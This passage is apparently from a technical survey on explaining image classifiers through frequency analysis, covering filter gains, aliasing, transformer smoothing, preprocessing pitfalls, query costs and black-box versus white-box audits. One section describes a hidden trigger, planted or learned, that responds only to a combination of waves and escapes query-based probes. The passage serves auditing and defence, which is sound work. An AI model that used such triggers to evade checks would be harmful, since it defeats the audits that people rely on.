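For the toy row (9, 7, 1, 1), with all patterns scaled to length one, the coefficients are 9 for the flat pattern, 5.66 and 4.24 for the two slow waves, and 1 for the fast wave. B's eight rectifier units output 9, 0, 5.66, 0, 4.24, 0, 1 and 0, and A receives (9, 7, 1, 1) as usual. Swapping the first two pixels changes the fast wave's coefficient to −1 and activates the other unit of its pair.

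B therefore contains units that each respond to only one wave, while A may contain none. Both networks return the same scores for every image, apart from rounding errors, so no number of queries can show which one produced them. Gradients with respect to the image can't either, because they are the same for any two networks that compute the same function, a property called implementation invariance.

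The difference matters to someone who wants to change the network. Deleting two units from B removes its response to the fast wave. Removing that response from A could require adjusting weights in many layers or putting a new filter in front of the network.

### The frequency response of a filter

With the weights, an analyst can calculate how a convolution filter treats each frequency without running a single image. The gain formula from the section on heat maps gives the answer. For the averaging filter (1, 2, 1)/4, the gain at u cycles per N pixels is

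$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(2\pi u/N)\big)$$

On four pixels, this is 1 for the flat pattern, 0.5 for the slow wave and 0 for the fast one. The filter turns the toy row into (6.5, 6, 2.5, 3), which has the same mean, half as much of the slow wave and none of the fast one.

The filter (−1, 0, 1), which subtracts the left neighbour from the right one, has gains of 0, 2 and 0, so it passes only the slow wave. The Sobel filter, a classic edge detector, uses the averaging weights down the image and these differences across it. It responds to brightness that changes at a moderate rate from left to right and little from top to bottom. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, describes most early filters in convolutional networks as oriented band-pass filters of this general kind. The first layer of a vision transformer also shows oriented patterns, but they cover a larger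 area.

These gains apply only to the convolution. The rectifier that usually follows creates frequencies that were not in its input. It turns the slow wave (1, 0, −1, 0) into (1, 0, 0, 0), which is the sum of a quarter of the flat pattern, half the slow wave and a quarter of the fast one.

### Aliasing

Layers that reduce the resolution can also turn one frequency into another, which is called aliasing. Keeping every second pixel of the fast wave (1, −1, 1, −1) leaves (1, 1), a flat pattern. In the toy row, the same step leaves (9, 1), whose mean is 5 instead of 4.5 because the fast wave's 0.5 has been added to it. Applying the averaging filter first removes the fast wave, and keeping every second value then gives (6.5, 2.5), with the correct mean. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, cite earlier evidence that even a blur over 2 × 2 blocks makes convolutional networks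 more accurate and more robust.

The first convolution of ResNet-50 moves two pixels at a time, so its output has 112 positions across and can represent at most 56 cycles. If its filters let through a wave of 100 cycles, aliasing makes it appear in the output as a wave of 12 cycles. A later unit that seems tuned to 12 cycles may therefore be responding to fine texture. Queries could reveal that a model reacts similarly to waves of 12 and 100 cycles, but only the weights show whether aliasing is the reason, and in which layer it happens.

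### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes the best-documented frequency units inside an ordinary classifier. These are fifteen units in one layer of InceptionV1, an early Google network, that respond when an image has fine detail on one side and little detail on the other. In photographs, this often happens where a sharp foreground meets a blurred background, but it also happens within a single object, for example between a music player's brushed metal and its smooth screen.

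To check this interpretation, they generated test images with a high-frequency pattern on one side and a low-frequency one on the other, varying the angle and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered all angles.

These tests need the units' activations but not the weights. They show what the units respond to but not how the network builds them, because two designs could produce the same responses. The network could combine earlier units that already respond most strongly to one direction, or it could take units that detect high or low frequencies at any angle and arrange them side by side.

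The weights support the second design. Most of the strong inputs to a detector fell into two groups, and the same two groups supplied all the detectors. Schubert and colleagues used matrix factorisation to summarise each group as one weighted combination of units, then tested the combinations on plain wave patterns. One responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, with little regard to angle. If H(p) and L(p) are their outputs at position p, a detector computes roughly

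$$\sum_p w(p)\,\big[H(p) - L(p)\big]$$

with positive weights w on one side and negative weights on the other. Rotating the pattern of weights gives a detector for another angle.

The account is incomplete. One of the input units already had spatial structure, though it contributed as if it were a plain high-frequency detector. For non-adjacent layers, the analysis ignores the rectifiers in between, an approximation that Schubert and colleagues say is not great.

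They also followed the weights forwards. Of the 20 units in the next layer with the strongest connections to the detectors, eight help to find boundaries and mostly ignore which side has the fine detail. This is good evidence about the circuit, but large weights don't show how much the final label depends on it. Switching off the 15 detectors and counting the changed labels would test this more directly.

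Similar detectors exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. Vision transformers can also separate frequencies. *AttentionViz* (2023), which visualises their internal vectors, identified an attention head (one of the parallel units that exchange information between parts of the image) that sorted wave patterns by frequency along one axis and by angle along the other.

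### Self-attention as a low-pass filter

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Self-attention then multiplies the tokens by learned "value" weights and replaces each token with a weighted average of all the results. The averaging weights are positive and add up to 1, so we would expect some smoothing.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, prove a theorem to this effect. If A is the matrix of averaging weights and z holds one number per token, then

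$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{\|\text{everything in } A^t z \text{ except the mean}\|}{\|\text{the mean part of } A^t z\|} = 0$$

Suppose four tokens have the values 9, 7, 1 and 1, and each token's new value is 0.4 times its own value plus 0.2 times each of the others. Applying this once gives 5.4, 5, 3.8 and 3.8. After three applications, every value is within 0.04 of the mean of 4.5.

Wang and colleagues call any such operation a low-pass filter, in a narrower sense than usual. Everything except the mean must eventually fade, but fast variation need not fade more than slow variation. In the example, both shrink to a fifth at each step. If each token instead gives a weight of 0.4 to itself, 0.4 to the token two places away and 0.1 to each neighbour, the result is (4.8, 4.2, 4.8, 4.2). The slow wave is gone and 60% of the fast wave remains, but the matrix still meets the definition.

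The theorem also covers only the averaging. Real transformers have skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, and MLPs, small networks that process each token separately. Wang and colleagues show that both can keep the variation from vanishing, but argue that they only slow its decline relative to the mean.

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, dispute that last step, because the outcome depends on the value weights and on the projection weights that follow them. Take the first averaging matrix again, add the skip connection, and let the two sets of weights together multiply the average by a number h:

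$$z_{\text{new}} = z + hAz$$

With h = 0.5, each layer multiplies the mean by 1.5 and the variation around it by 1.1, so the tokens become relatively smoother. With h = −0.5 and the same attention, the factors are 0.5 and 0.9, so the variation grows by 80% relative to the mean.

Dovonon and colleagues then measured trained models. Four ImageNet transformers became smoother with depth, but a small one trained on CIFAR became less smooth, and a language model alternated between the two. Their mathematics assumes fixed attention and leaves out the MLPs, so it explains these results only in part. But the measurements show that smoothing isn't inevitable. We therefore need a classifier's weights or activations to tell what it does to frequencies, even if we know it is a transformer. Later papers often still state the claim without this qualification. *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for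 Dense Prediction* (2025), for instance, describes attention as strongly low-pass and adds inverted copies of its filters to compensate.

### Following frequencies through the layers

Park and Kim compared the highest frequency with the lowest in the activations after each step of a vision transformer. Attention almost always reduced the share of high frequencies and the MLPs increased it, except in the early layers, where attention increased it too. An MLP can do this without mixing neighbouring tokens because its nonlinear units can create fast variation from slow variation, as the rectifier did above.

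Park and Kim conclude that attention draws on low-frequency signals and convolution on high-frequency ones. They support this with noise tests, in which the transformer was more vulnerable to low-frequency noise and ResNet to high-frequency noise. But frequency across tokens differs from frequency in the image. A common transformer divides a 224-pixel image into 14 × 14 patches, so the fastest variation across a row of tokens is 7 cycles, while the image can hold 112. Stripes of 56 cycles look the same in every 16-pixel patch, so they produce a flat pattern across the tokens, which averaging does not change. A transformer can therefore smooth its tokens heavily and still respond to fine texture, which fits the earlier finding that one transformer's input gradient favoured middle and high frequencies.

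In *Spec²R*, Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026) tracked the same kind of frequencies through DINO, a transformer trained without labels, and DeiT-III, a transformer trained on labelled images. For each image, they found the three directions in which the final tokens varied most, projected the tokens of every earlier block onto these directions, and calculated the average frequency. The average frequency fell through the first seven blocks of DINO but rose in DeiT-III. Attention hardly ever raised it in either model, but the MLPs in blocks 5 to 8 of DeiT-III did.

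They then retrained only DeiT-III's MLPs and its final classification layer on about 83,000 images, with a penalty on any rise in frequency from one block to the next. In the last block, the share of the best head's attention that fell inside the labelled object's box rose from 66% to 86%, compared with 79% for DINO's best head, although the attention layers' weights had not changed. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the training also used two other penalties, so the frequency penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

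One of those penalties kept the new model's outputs close to the old one's. The two models are a realistic, if imperfect, counterpart to networks A and B. They have similar outputs on ordinary images but are organised differently inside. Someone could still tell them apart with queries alone, because the retrained model is more robust to adversarial images.

Two studies from 2026 disagree somewhat about vision-language models. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) examined three image encoders on six benchmarks and found that each kept much the same frequency profile whatever the task, which makes sense because the encoder never receives the question. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) looked at the layers after the images enter the language model. In one of the three designs it compared, activations had more high-frequency content for documents and charts than for ordinary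 photographs, until a sharp drop in the final layers. The finer detail in documents can't be the only explanation, because the other two designs showed no such difference.

### The spectral accessibility study

Kitessa and Zhao avoid the confusion between tokens and pixels because their linear formulas, described in the first section, predict the frequency content of the image itself. They fitted one formula per band on 80% of their images and tested the formulas on the rest. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual share of energy on ImageNet, averaged over the 12 bands.

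| Encoder | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.331 | 0.714 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.260 | 0.761 | 0.568 | 0.562 |
| DINOv2 | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.508 |

They attribute the low values at the first layer to its small field of view, but their method is a more likely cause. They averaged the first layer's output over all patches, which cancels every wave except those that complete a whole number of cycles in each patch. The layer is also linear, whereas energy is a squared quantity. A photograph and its negative have the same energy in every band, but the result of a linear formula applied to this layer changes in opposite directions for the two. The values may rise towards the middle only because the later layers compute something like a square, which makes energy easy to read out, so the rise doesn't show that the network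 recovers lost information.

The fall from the middle to the last layer is more informative, because it is similar in all three encoders and appeared again on another dataset, COCO. Kitessa and Zhao compared the final step, from the last layer to the output, with random projections. CLIP's output has fewer numbers than its last layer, and a random projection to that shorter length lost about as much frequency information as CLIP's learned projection did. DINOv2's output was worse than the random baseline in every band, especially at low and middle frequencies.

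Kitessa and Zhao conclude that DINOv2's final pooling discards frequency information. But their "last layer" figure comes from the average of the patch tokens, and their "output" figure comes from a separate summary token in the same layer. The network doesn't compute one from the other, so the comparison shows that less frequency information is accessible in the summary token, not that a step between them removed it. They acknowledge that the study is observational and that a nonlinear formula might recover more.

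### What later layers can undo

Reading a filter's weights can give the wrong idea of how the whole network behaves. Krishnamachari and colleagues point out that if a network's filters are smoothed to make it less sensitive to high frequencies, as had been proposed earlier, later layers can in principle reverse the smoothing. For example, the filter (1, 4, 1)/6 has gains of 1 for the flat pattern, 0.67 for the slow wave and 0.33 for the fast one. If a later layer has gains of 1, 1.5 and 3, the two together pass all three patterns unchanged. This is one reason to penalise the gradient of the whole network, as Krishnamachari and colleagues did with their Fourier-regularised models.

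Network B could lead to the opposite mistake. It has a pair of units for every wave, including waves that A ignores, so a list of B's frequency-tuned units would greatly overstate the number of frequencies that affect its answers. Similarly, a frequency-tuned unit in a real network may not affect the output, and neither may a band that a linear formula can read from the network's activations. To find out whether either does, the experimenter has to change something and look at the output. Testing frequencies in the image this way requires only queries.

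The weights can prove that a network doesn't respond to a frequency in any image if every filter in the first layer has zero gain at that frequency and no other path leads around the layer. For example, the averaging filter (1, 2, 1)/4 removes the fast wave entirely, and no later layer can restore it. Queries can't prove that a network never responds to a frequency, because an untested image might be an exception. Trained filters rarely have gains of exactly zero, so an analyst would usually have to limit the network's possible response by multiplying small gains by the largest amplification possible in later layers, and that limit may be too loose to be useful.

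### Guessing the architecture from answers

Queries can't determine a network's internals, but they can support good guesses. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh, Augustin and colleagues trained thousands of digit classifiers that differed in 12 attributes, such as filter size, number of layers and training method. They trained a second network to predict these attributes from a classifier's answers to a fixed set of images.

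Given all ten of a network's output probabilities for each of 100 images, the method identified the network's attributes correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 35% by chance. Accuracy was higher for two attributes that affect how a network handles frequencies, at 95% for whether it used max-pooling and 85% for filter size (chance was 50% for each). Adding images beyond about 500 helped little.

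With only the top label for each image, the average fell to 39.5%, barely above chance. Oh and colleagues write that 100 single labels reveal a great deal, but their claim is about the least likely label, which gave 54%. Commercial services return the most likely labels.

The method's guesses also got worse when the target had more layers than any network in the training collection, keeping about 77% of their advantage over chance. On ImageNet, the method used 100 images to identify which of five architecture families a classifier belonged to, with 90% accuracy. That test had only 19 classifiers, and the training collection always included networks closely related to the target.

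A guess like this can be useful for a frequency explanation. If a classifier probably uses max-pooling, some of the high-frequency power in its estimated gradient probably comes from the pooling. Four different convolutional networks have high-low frequency detectors at about the same depth, so another one quite likely has them too, and someone could guess this without sending any queries. But the evidence in each case is that the network resembles others whose insides are known. Oh and colleagues' method would make the same prediction for networks A and B from their outputs, and a prediction about whether the first layer computes Fourier coefficients would be wrong for one of them.

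## Practical limits of a query-only study

The query counts so far assume that the network receives exactly the image the experimenter made and that the experimenter receives its exact scores. A hosted classifier guarantees neither. The service decodes the uploaded file, usually resizes it, and may crop or recompress it before the network runs. It may also round the scores or omit some before returning them.

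### Clipping and compression

Pixel values are limited to the range 0–255. Suppose a patch of sky has a brightness of 250, and the experimenter adds a fine wave that alternates between +20 and −20. The pixels should alternate between 270 and 230, but the 270s are stored as 255. This reduces the wave's amplitude from 20 to 12.5 and the patch's mean brightness from 250 to 242.5. About a quarter of the change's energy is now a low-frequency darkening of the sky, yet a heat map would show any resulting classification error at the fine wave's frequency.

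Lowering an image's contrast before adding the wave leaves room for it in the pixel range, but this can distort comparisons between models, as it seems to have done in the first critical-band study. It is usually better to keep the contrast, transform the difference between the saved file and the original image, and drop images in which too much of the change has moved to other frequencies.

JPEG compression does more damage to faint waves. It applies the cosine transform to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds the coefficients, mostly in larger steps at higher frequencies. In the standard brightness table at quality 50, the step is 11 for the slowest horizontal wave and 99 for the fastest diagonal one. A coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero. In a smooth part of the picture, the slow wave disappears if it changes a typical pixel by less than 0.7 brightness levels, and the fast one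 if it changes a typical pixel by less than 6.2. The earlier gradient example used a change of length 2.5 to compensate for two-decimal scores, which amounts to about 3 levels. At the highest diagonal frequency, compression would delete this change, so the estimated slope would be zero. Uploading a lossless PNG avoids this, unless the service recompresses the image.

### Resizing and cropping

Suppose the network takes images 224 pixels wide and the experimenter uploads photographs 1,024 pixels wide. The uploads can hold waves of up to 512 cycles per image width, but the network's input can hold only 112. If the service smooths the image properly before shrinking it, it removes everything above 112 cycles. A heat map over the full range would then show about 95% of the frequencies as harmless, even though those waves never reached the network.

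Poor smoothing causes a different error through aliasing. A wave of 200 cycles, sampled at 224 points, looks like a wave of 24 cycles. The heat map would then show a sensitivity at 200 cycles that belongs to 24. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) found this kind of error in common software. When two widely used programs shrank a 1,024-pixel portrait to 299 pixels, hair and glasses came out noisier than with a third program that smoothed the picture first. *SysNoise* (2023) also found that OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg can decode the same JPEG file into different pixel values, and that accuracy drops when a deployed model uses a different decoder from the one used in training.

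Many pipelines also shrink an image to 256 pixels and keep only the central 224. The crop discards 23% of the area and changes the frequency scale, so a wave with 112 cycles across the upload has 98 across the network's input.

Resizing can also make two different images identical. Averaging neighbouring pairs turns both of the toy rows (9, 7, 1, 1) and (10, 6, 2, 0) into (8, 1). Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, used this to build pairs of images that have different correct answers but reach a vision-language model as the same numbers. Common resizing programs use whole-number weights, so some changes cancel completely. Of 20 preprocessing configurations, 17 allowed such pairs and the other three provably did not, at least with this method of construction. No number of queries can distinguish the two images in such a pair, and the network isn't responsible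 for the failure. Exact cancellation takes careful design, however. When the researchers simply rounded 72 candidates to whole brightness levels, none matched completely, although only about 1% of the resized values differed.

An overlooked resizing step has already misled researchers. Imagen, a Google image generator that can also serve as a classifier, set a record for human-like errors on a standard benchmark. When an image's shape and texture suggested different classes, and Imagen chose one of the two, it chose the shape 99% of the time. It also favoured low frequencies. One proposed explanation was that Imagen had been trained to generate images. But Wolff, Klein and colleagues noted in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) that Imagen first shrinks every image to 64 × 64 pixels, which leaves at most 32 cycles across the image. They shrank images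 to the same size for a CLIP model that had not been trained to generate anything. Its preference for shape rose, and its agreement with people's errors rose from 0.28 to 0.35 (1 is perfect agreement), above Imagen's 0.31. Resizing alone can therefore produce the effect, though a test on a different network can't rule out that Imagen's training also contributed.

An experimenter can look for hidden resizing by uploading the same photograph at several sizes, such as 224, 448 and 1,024 pixels, and finding the frequency above which added waves stop changing the scores. The waves should have the same brightness amplitude at every size, so a wave of norm 15.7 at 224 pixels needs a norm of 72 at 1,024. If the cut-off is 112 cycles per image width for both larger uploads, the service probably shrinks them to 224 pixels. If the cut-off keeps rising with upload size, that suggests the service uses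 the extra detail. If waves of 200 and 24 cycles have similar effects, the service probably isn't smoothing the image enough before shrinking it. A cut-off at 112 cycles could also come from a network that ignores higher frequencies, but a strong wave would then usually still change the unrounded scores a little.

Cakiroglu and colleagues note that Hu and colleagues recovered preprocessing settings through queries in 2026. Once experimenters know the size to which the service resizes images, they can shrink their images to that size before uploading them, so the service does not need to resize them.

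### Restricted and unstable answers

The form of the answer determines which methods still work.

| What the service returns | Methods that still work | Methods that suffer most |
|---|---|---|
| One label | heat maps, critical-band masking, filtering by radius, smallest wave that changes the answer | Occluded Frequency, Shapley values, WCAM, gradient estimates |
| A few top scores | all label methods, removal of single bands | WCAM and Shapley values, when masks push the class off the list |
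| Scores rounded to two decimals | all label methods, removal of whole bands | gradient estimates |
| Probabilities very close to 1 | all label methods, strong masks | gradient estimates, removal of weak bands |
| Different scores for the same image | averages over many images | fine WCAM maps, gradient estimates |
| Answers from a model that changes during the study | any method with its queries in random order | any method that tests one band after another |

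Mask-based methods can work with labels if the experimenter scores each answer 1 when the label stays the same and 0 when it changes. This works best when about half of the masks change the label. If none do, the score never varies and the Sobol indices are undefined.

When a service returns only the top scores, a class missing from the list scored no higher than the lowest score shown. If the lowest of five listed scores is 0.03, a class that goes from 0.90 to unlisted has dropped by between 0.87 and 0.90, which is precise enough to measure the effect of removing one band. In WCAM, the masks halve the coefficients on average, so the class being explained may be missing from many replies. Running the calculation once with zeros for the missing scores and once with their upper bounds shows how much they affect the result.

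Random variation is especially damaging to WCAM because the method squares small differences in score. Suppose the masked images' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, or a variance of 0.04. If the contributions of the 784 cells roughly add up, the average cell accounts for 0.13% of the variance. If repeated queries of the same image vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, this adds 0.01²/0.04, or 0.25%, to every cell's index, twice the average cell's true share. Rounding scores to two decimals adds about a twelfth as much. With 12 bands instead of 784 cells, the average share is 8.3% and neither problem matters much. The experimenter can also estimate the random variance by sending some images twice, and then subtract it.

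If the provider updates the model unannounced during the experiment, the change can look like a frequency effect. For example, if the experimenter tests low frequencies on Monday and high ones on Tuesday, and the provider installs a more robust model overnight, high frequencies will look less harmful than they are. Shuffling the queries prevents this error, but the results then average over two models. Sending the same 50 unaltered images every hour would reveal most updates, and some services let users request a fixed version of the model.

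### Models that answer in words

A model that replies in prose gives no score unless the provider also returns log-probabilities, so researchers have to construct one.

When log-probabilities are available, the score can be the change in the correct answer's log-probability after an image is altered. Bucarelli and colleagues measured this change on open models and found that it depended on how much detail the question required. For example, the answer to "What colour is the cup left of the chair?" was more sensitive to image damage than the answer to "Is there a cup?"

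When a model returns only text, researchers usually score it by the share of correct or affirmative answers over many images. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues measured detection by counting "yes" answers. They also removed frequencies from photographs and recorded the fall in accuracy. Both InternVL3 models lost the most accuracy when the frequencies they detected best were removed. But the researchers removed the same amount of energy from every band. Photographs hold most of their energy at low frequencies, so this deletes a much smaller share of a low band than of a high one. The results therefore don't show how much the models rely on a whole band.

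Studies of blur also use accuracy. *BYO-Eval* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and other models on blurred pictures of chess and poker scenes. The models did better when the prompt was a statement than when they had to fill in a missing word. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports benchmark scores under motion and defocus blur. Defocus blur barely changed one of LLaVA-1.5's scores, from 66.0 to 66.2, but lowered another from 58.2 to 54.1.

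Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) used two other scores in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*. They asked models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely an image was to be real, and changed high frequencies step by step to push the rating up or down. For captions, they changed middle frequencies and used CLIP to measure how far the new caption had moved from the old one. Both scores need only text from the model under study. But the rating is coarse, and the caption score partly depends on how CLIP measures similarity. The procedure also searches for harmful changes, so it can show that they exist but not how the model responds to each frequency on average.

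For a frequency profile, it seems safer to give the model a fixed list of labels, count its correct answers, and repeat the test with several wordings of the prompt. Testing seven bands on 100 images with five wordings takes 3,500 queries. The wordings share the same images, so the standard error for each band can still be about 5 percentage points.

### What the queries cost

Kasmi and colleagues tested WCAM on 100 ImageNet images, which takes 628,800 queries per network at their settings. Computing the explanations took a couple of hours per network. The same queries would take 17 and a half hours through a service that answers ten per second.

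The price is modest. At Oracle's listed rate of $0.25 per 1,000 classified images, the 100 explanations would cost about $157. Google Cloud charges separately for each type of analysis. Its labels cost $1.50 per 1,000 after 1,000 free units each month, so the same study would cost about $942. Specialised services can cost more. Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* lists $4.50 per 1,000 for matching photographs with a product catalogue, which would bring the total to about $2,825.

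| Queries | Price at Oracle's rate | Time at ten a second | What they can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.25 | under 2 minutes | label-only profiles of five images over 12 bands, or Sobol indices of 12 bands for two images |
| 10,000 | $2.50 | 17 minutes | a heat map of seven bands on 1,000 images, or one WCAM explanation |
| 1,000,000 | $250 | 28 hours | a map of 1,985 frequencies on 500 images, or 159 WCAM explanations |

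Money isn't the main obstacle for most questions about frequency bands. Even the published ImageNet heat map, with its 99 million queries, would cost about $25,000 at Oracle's rate, and most of that would pay for unnecessary precision.

### Triggers that the probes never include

Extra queries reduce random error, but they can't reveal behaviour that none of them sets off. Suppose a network's score for "stop sign" includes the term

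$$50 \times \max(0,\; a + b + c - 2.9)$$

where a, b and c are the strengths of three particular waves, each between 0 and 1. Any one or two of the waves leave the term at zero, but all three at full strength add 5 points. Someone could have planted such a trigger deliberately, or it could have arisen in training.

A heat map is made by adding one wave at a time, so it would miss a trigger that requires several waves together. Testing every group of three among the 514 frequencies of a 32-pixel image would take 22.5 million queries, even with one photograph and a single phase and strength for each wave. Groups of four would take 2.9 billion. A trigger could also be something other than a combination of waves, such as a sticker of a certain shape on a certain background.

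If a million random probes never trigger the behaviour, the experimenter can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about three in a million probes of the same kind. That could be reassuring about ordinary use, but the bound does not apply to images designed to trigger the behaviour.

Gradients don't always solve this problem, because the term above stays at zero on ordinary images and so its gradient is zero too. The threshold in a real network may be less abrupt, in which case gradients can guide a search towards the trigger. Someone with the weights can also look for the unit responsible, although it may be difficult to find among millions of others.

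### UNBOX

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a query-only method can describe in words what a classifier has learned to recognise as a given class. The method needs only the classifier's probability for that class, not photographs or the class's name.

The method starts with a prompt such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator produces an image from the prompt, and the classifier returns its probability for the target class. The method compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones to see whether the prompt is improving. A language model then suggests a change, and a second instance of the model rewrites the prompt. This repeats for up to 1,000 steps, or until the classifier gives the target label to ten images in a row. The method also generates images from individual words in the best prompts, and the five words with the highest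 probabilities become the class's description.

UNBOX was tested on 30 ImageNet classes and compared with three methods that need a network's weights. Two of those, WWW and CLIPDissect, also need a set of images. One test measured how close the descriptions were to the class names, and another measured how well they matched photographs of the class.

| Method | Names, ResNet-50 | Names, ViT-B/16 | Photographs, ResNet-50 | Photographs, ViT-B/16 |
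|---|---|---|---|---|
| WWW | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| CLIPDissect | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| DEXTER (weights only) | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| UNBOX | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Random words | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

These results are impressive for a method that receives only one number per image. But WWW and CLIPDissect label individual units inside a network, and the researchers had to assemble class descriptions from those labels. The comparison therefore tests both methods on a task they were not designed for. Carnemolla and colleagues also acknowledge that matching the class name is an ambiguous goal, because a classifier may have learned something else. For ResNet-50's "snorkel" class, UNBOX found water, waves and marine animals, which is more useful than the word "snorkel".

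It also found that a bird classifier used branches and water in the background to separate land birds from waterbirds. Retraining with this information produced 88.6% accuracy on the worst-performing group of images, compared with 62.6% for standard training. The retraining used the original training images, so only the discovery of the bias relied on queries alone.

UNBOX is weakest when a classifier depends on fine texture or colour patterns, because changing the words then barely changes the probability. These are also the cases where a frequency explanation would be most useful. The paper's example is the howler monkey class, for which the search oscillated and converged poorly. Wavelet masks can test such texture directly, but they don't provide a name for it.

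UNBOX also needs precise scores, since it reacts to changes in probability of just over 0.0001. Rounding to two decimals, or hiding low scores, would leave it without guidance early in the search. Its main expense is computing time. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two H100 processors, which adds up to as much as 4.2 hours per class, while a thousand queries cost $0.25 at Oracle's rate.

### How much access an audit needs

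Researchers disagree about whether queries are enough for an audit, in which outsiders check a system against agreed criteria. Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that they aren't. Queries give auditors little basis for predicting how a system will behave on untested inputs, and don't let them study its components separately. The results can be misleading, explanations built from queries are often unreliable, and finding a failure doesn't show how to repair it. White-box access lets auditors search for failures more effectively, inspect the system's internals and experiment with further training. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation and information about the training data.

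Several of these objections apply to frequency explanations. Imagen illustrates the problem with components, because its resizing step looked like a property of the network. The hidden trigger is an example of the problem with untested inputs. The claim that query-based explanations are unreliable has less support here. Query and gradient methods had overlapping scores on the pixel-map benchmarks, and gradient maps contained noise from the network's pooling layers.

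*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for auditors, because queries protect trade secrets and personal data and are easier to standardise. Auditors would get more access when the question requires it. This rule seems to suit frequency explanations. Queries can directly show whether a classifier fails when an image loses its fine detail, and reading the weights would add little to that answer, but queries can't show which layer to change.

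An owner can also provide more than ordinary queries without releasing the weights. Returning the input gradient with each answer would let an auditor compute Fourier-sensitivity and WAM. But gradients make a model much easier to copy, so the owner might compute the gradient privately and return only its energy in 12 bands. An outsider could check any of those figures with the random-noise estimate described earlier, which takes 400 queries for an error of about 10%. For questions about layers, the owner could grant de facto white-box access by running the auditor's code on the model and returning the results.

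An owner can solve many of the problems described above without giving outsiders access to gradients. If the owner states how the service resizes and compresses images, returns unrounded scores and keeps one version of the model available, an outsider can study the network's responses to frequency through queries alone.
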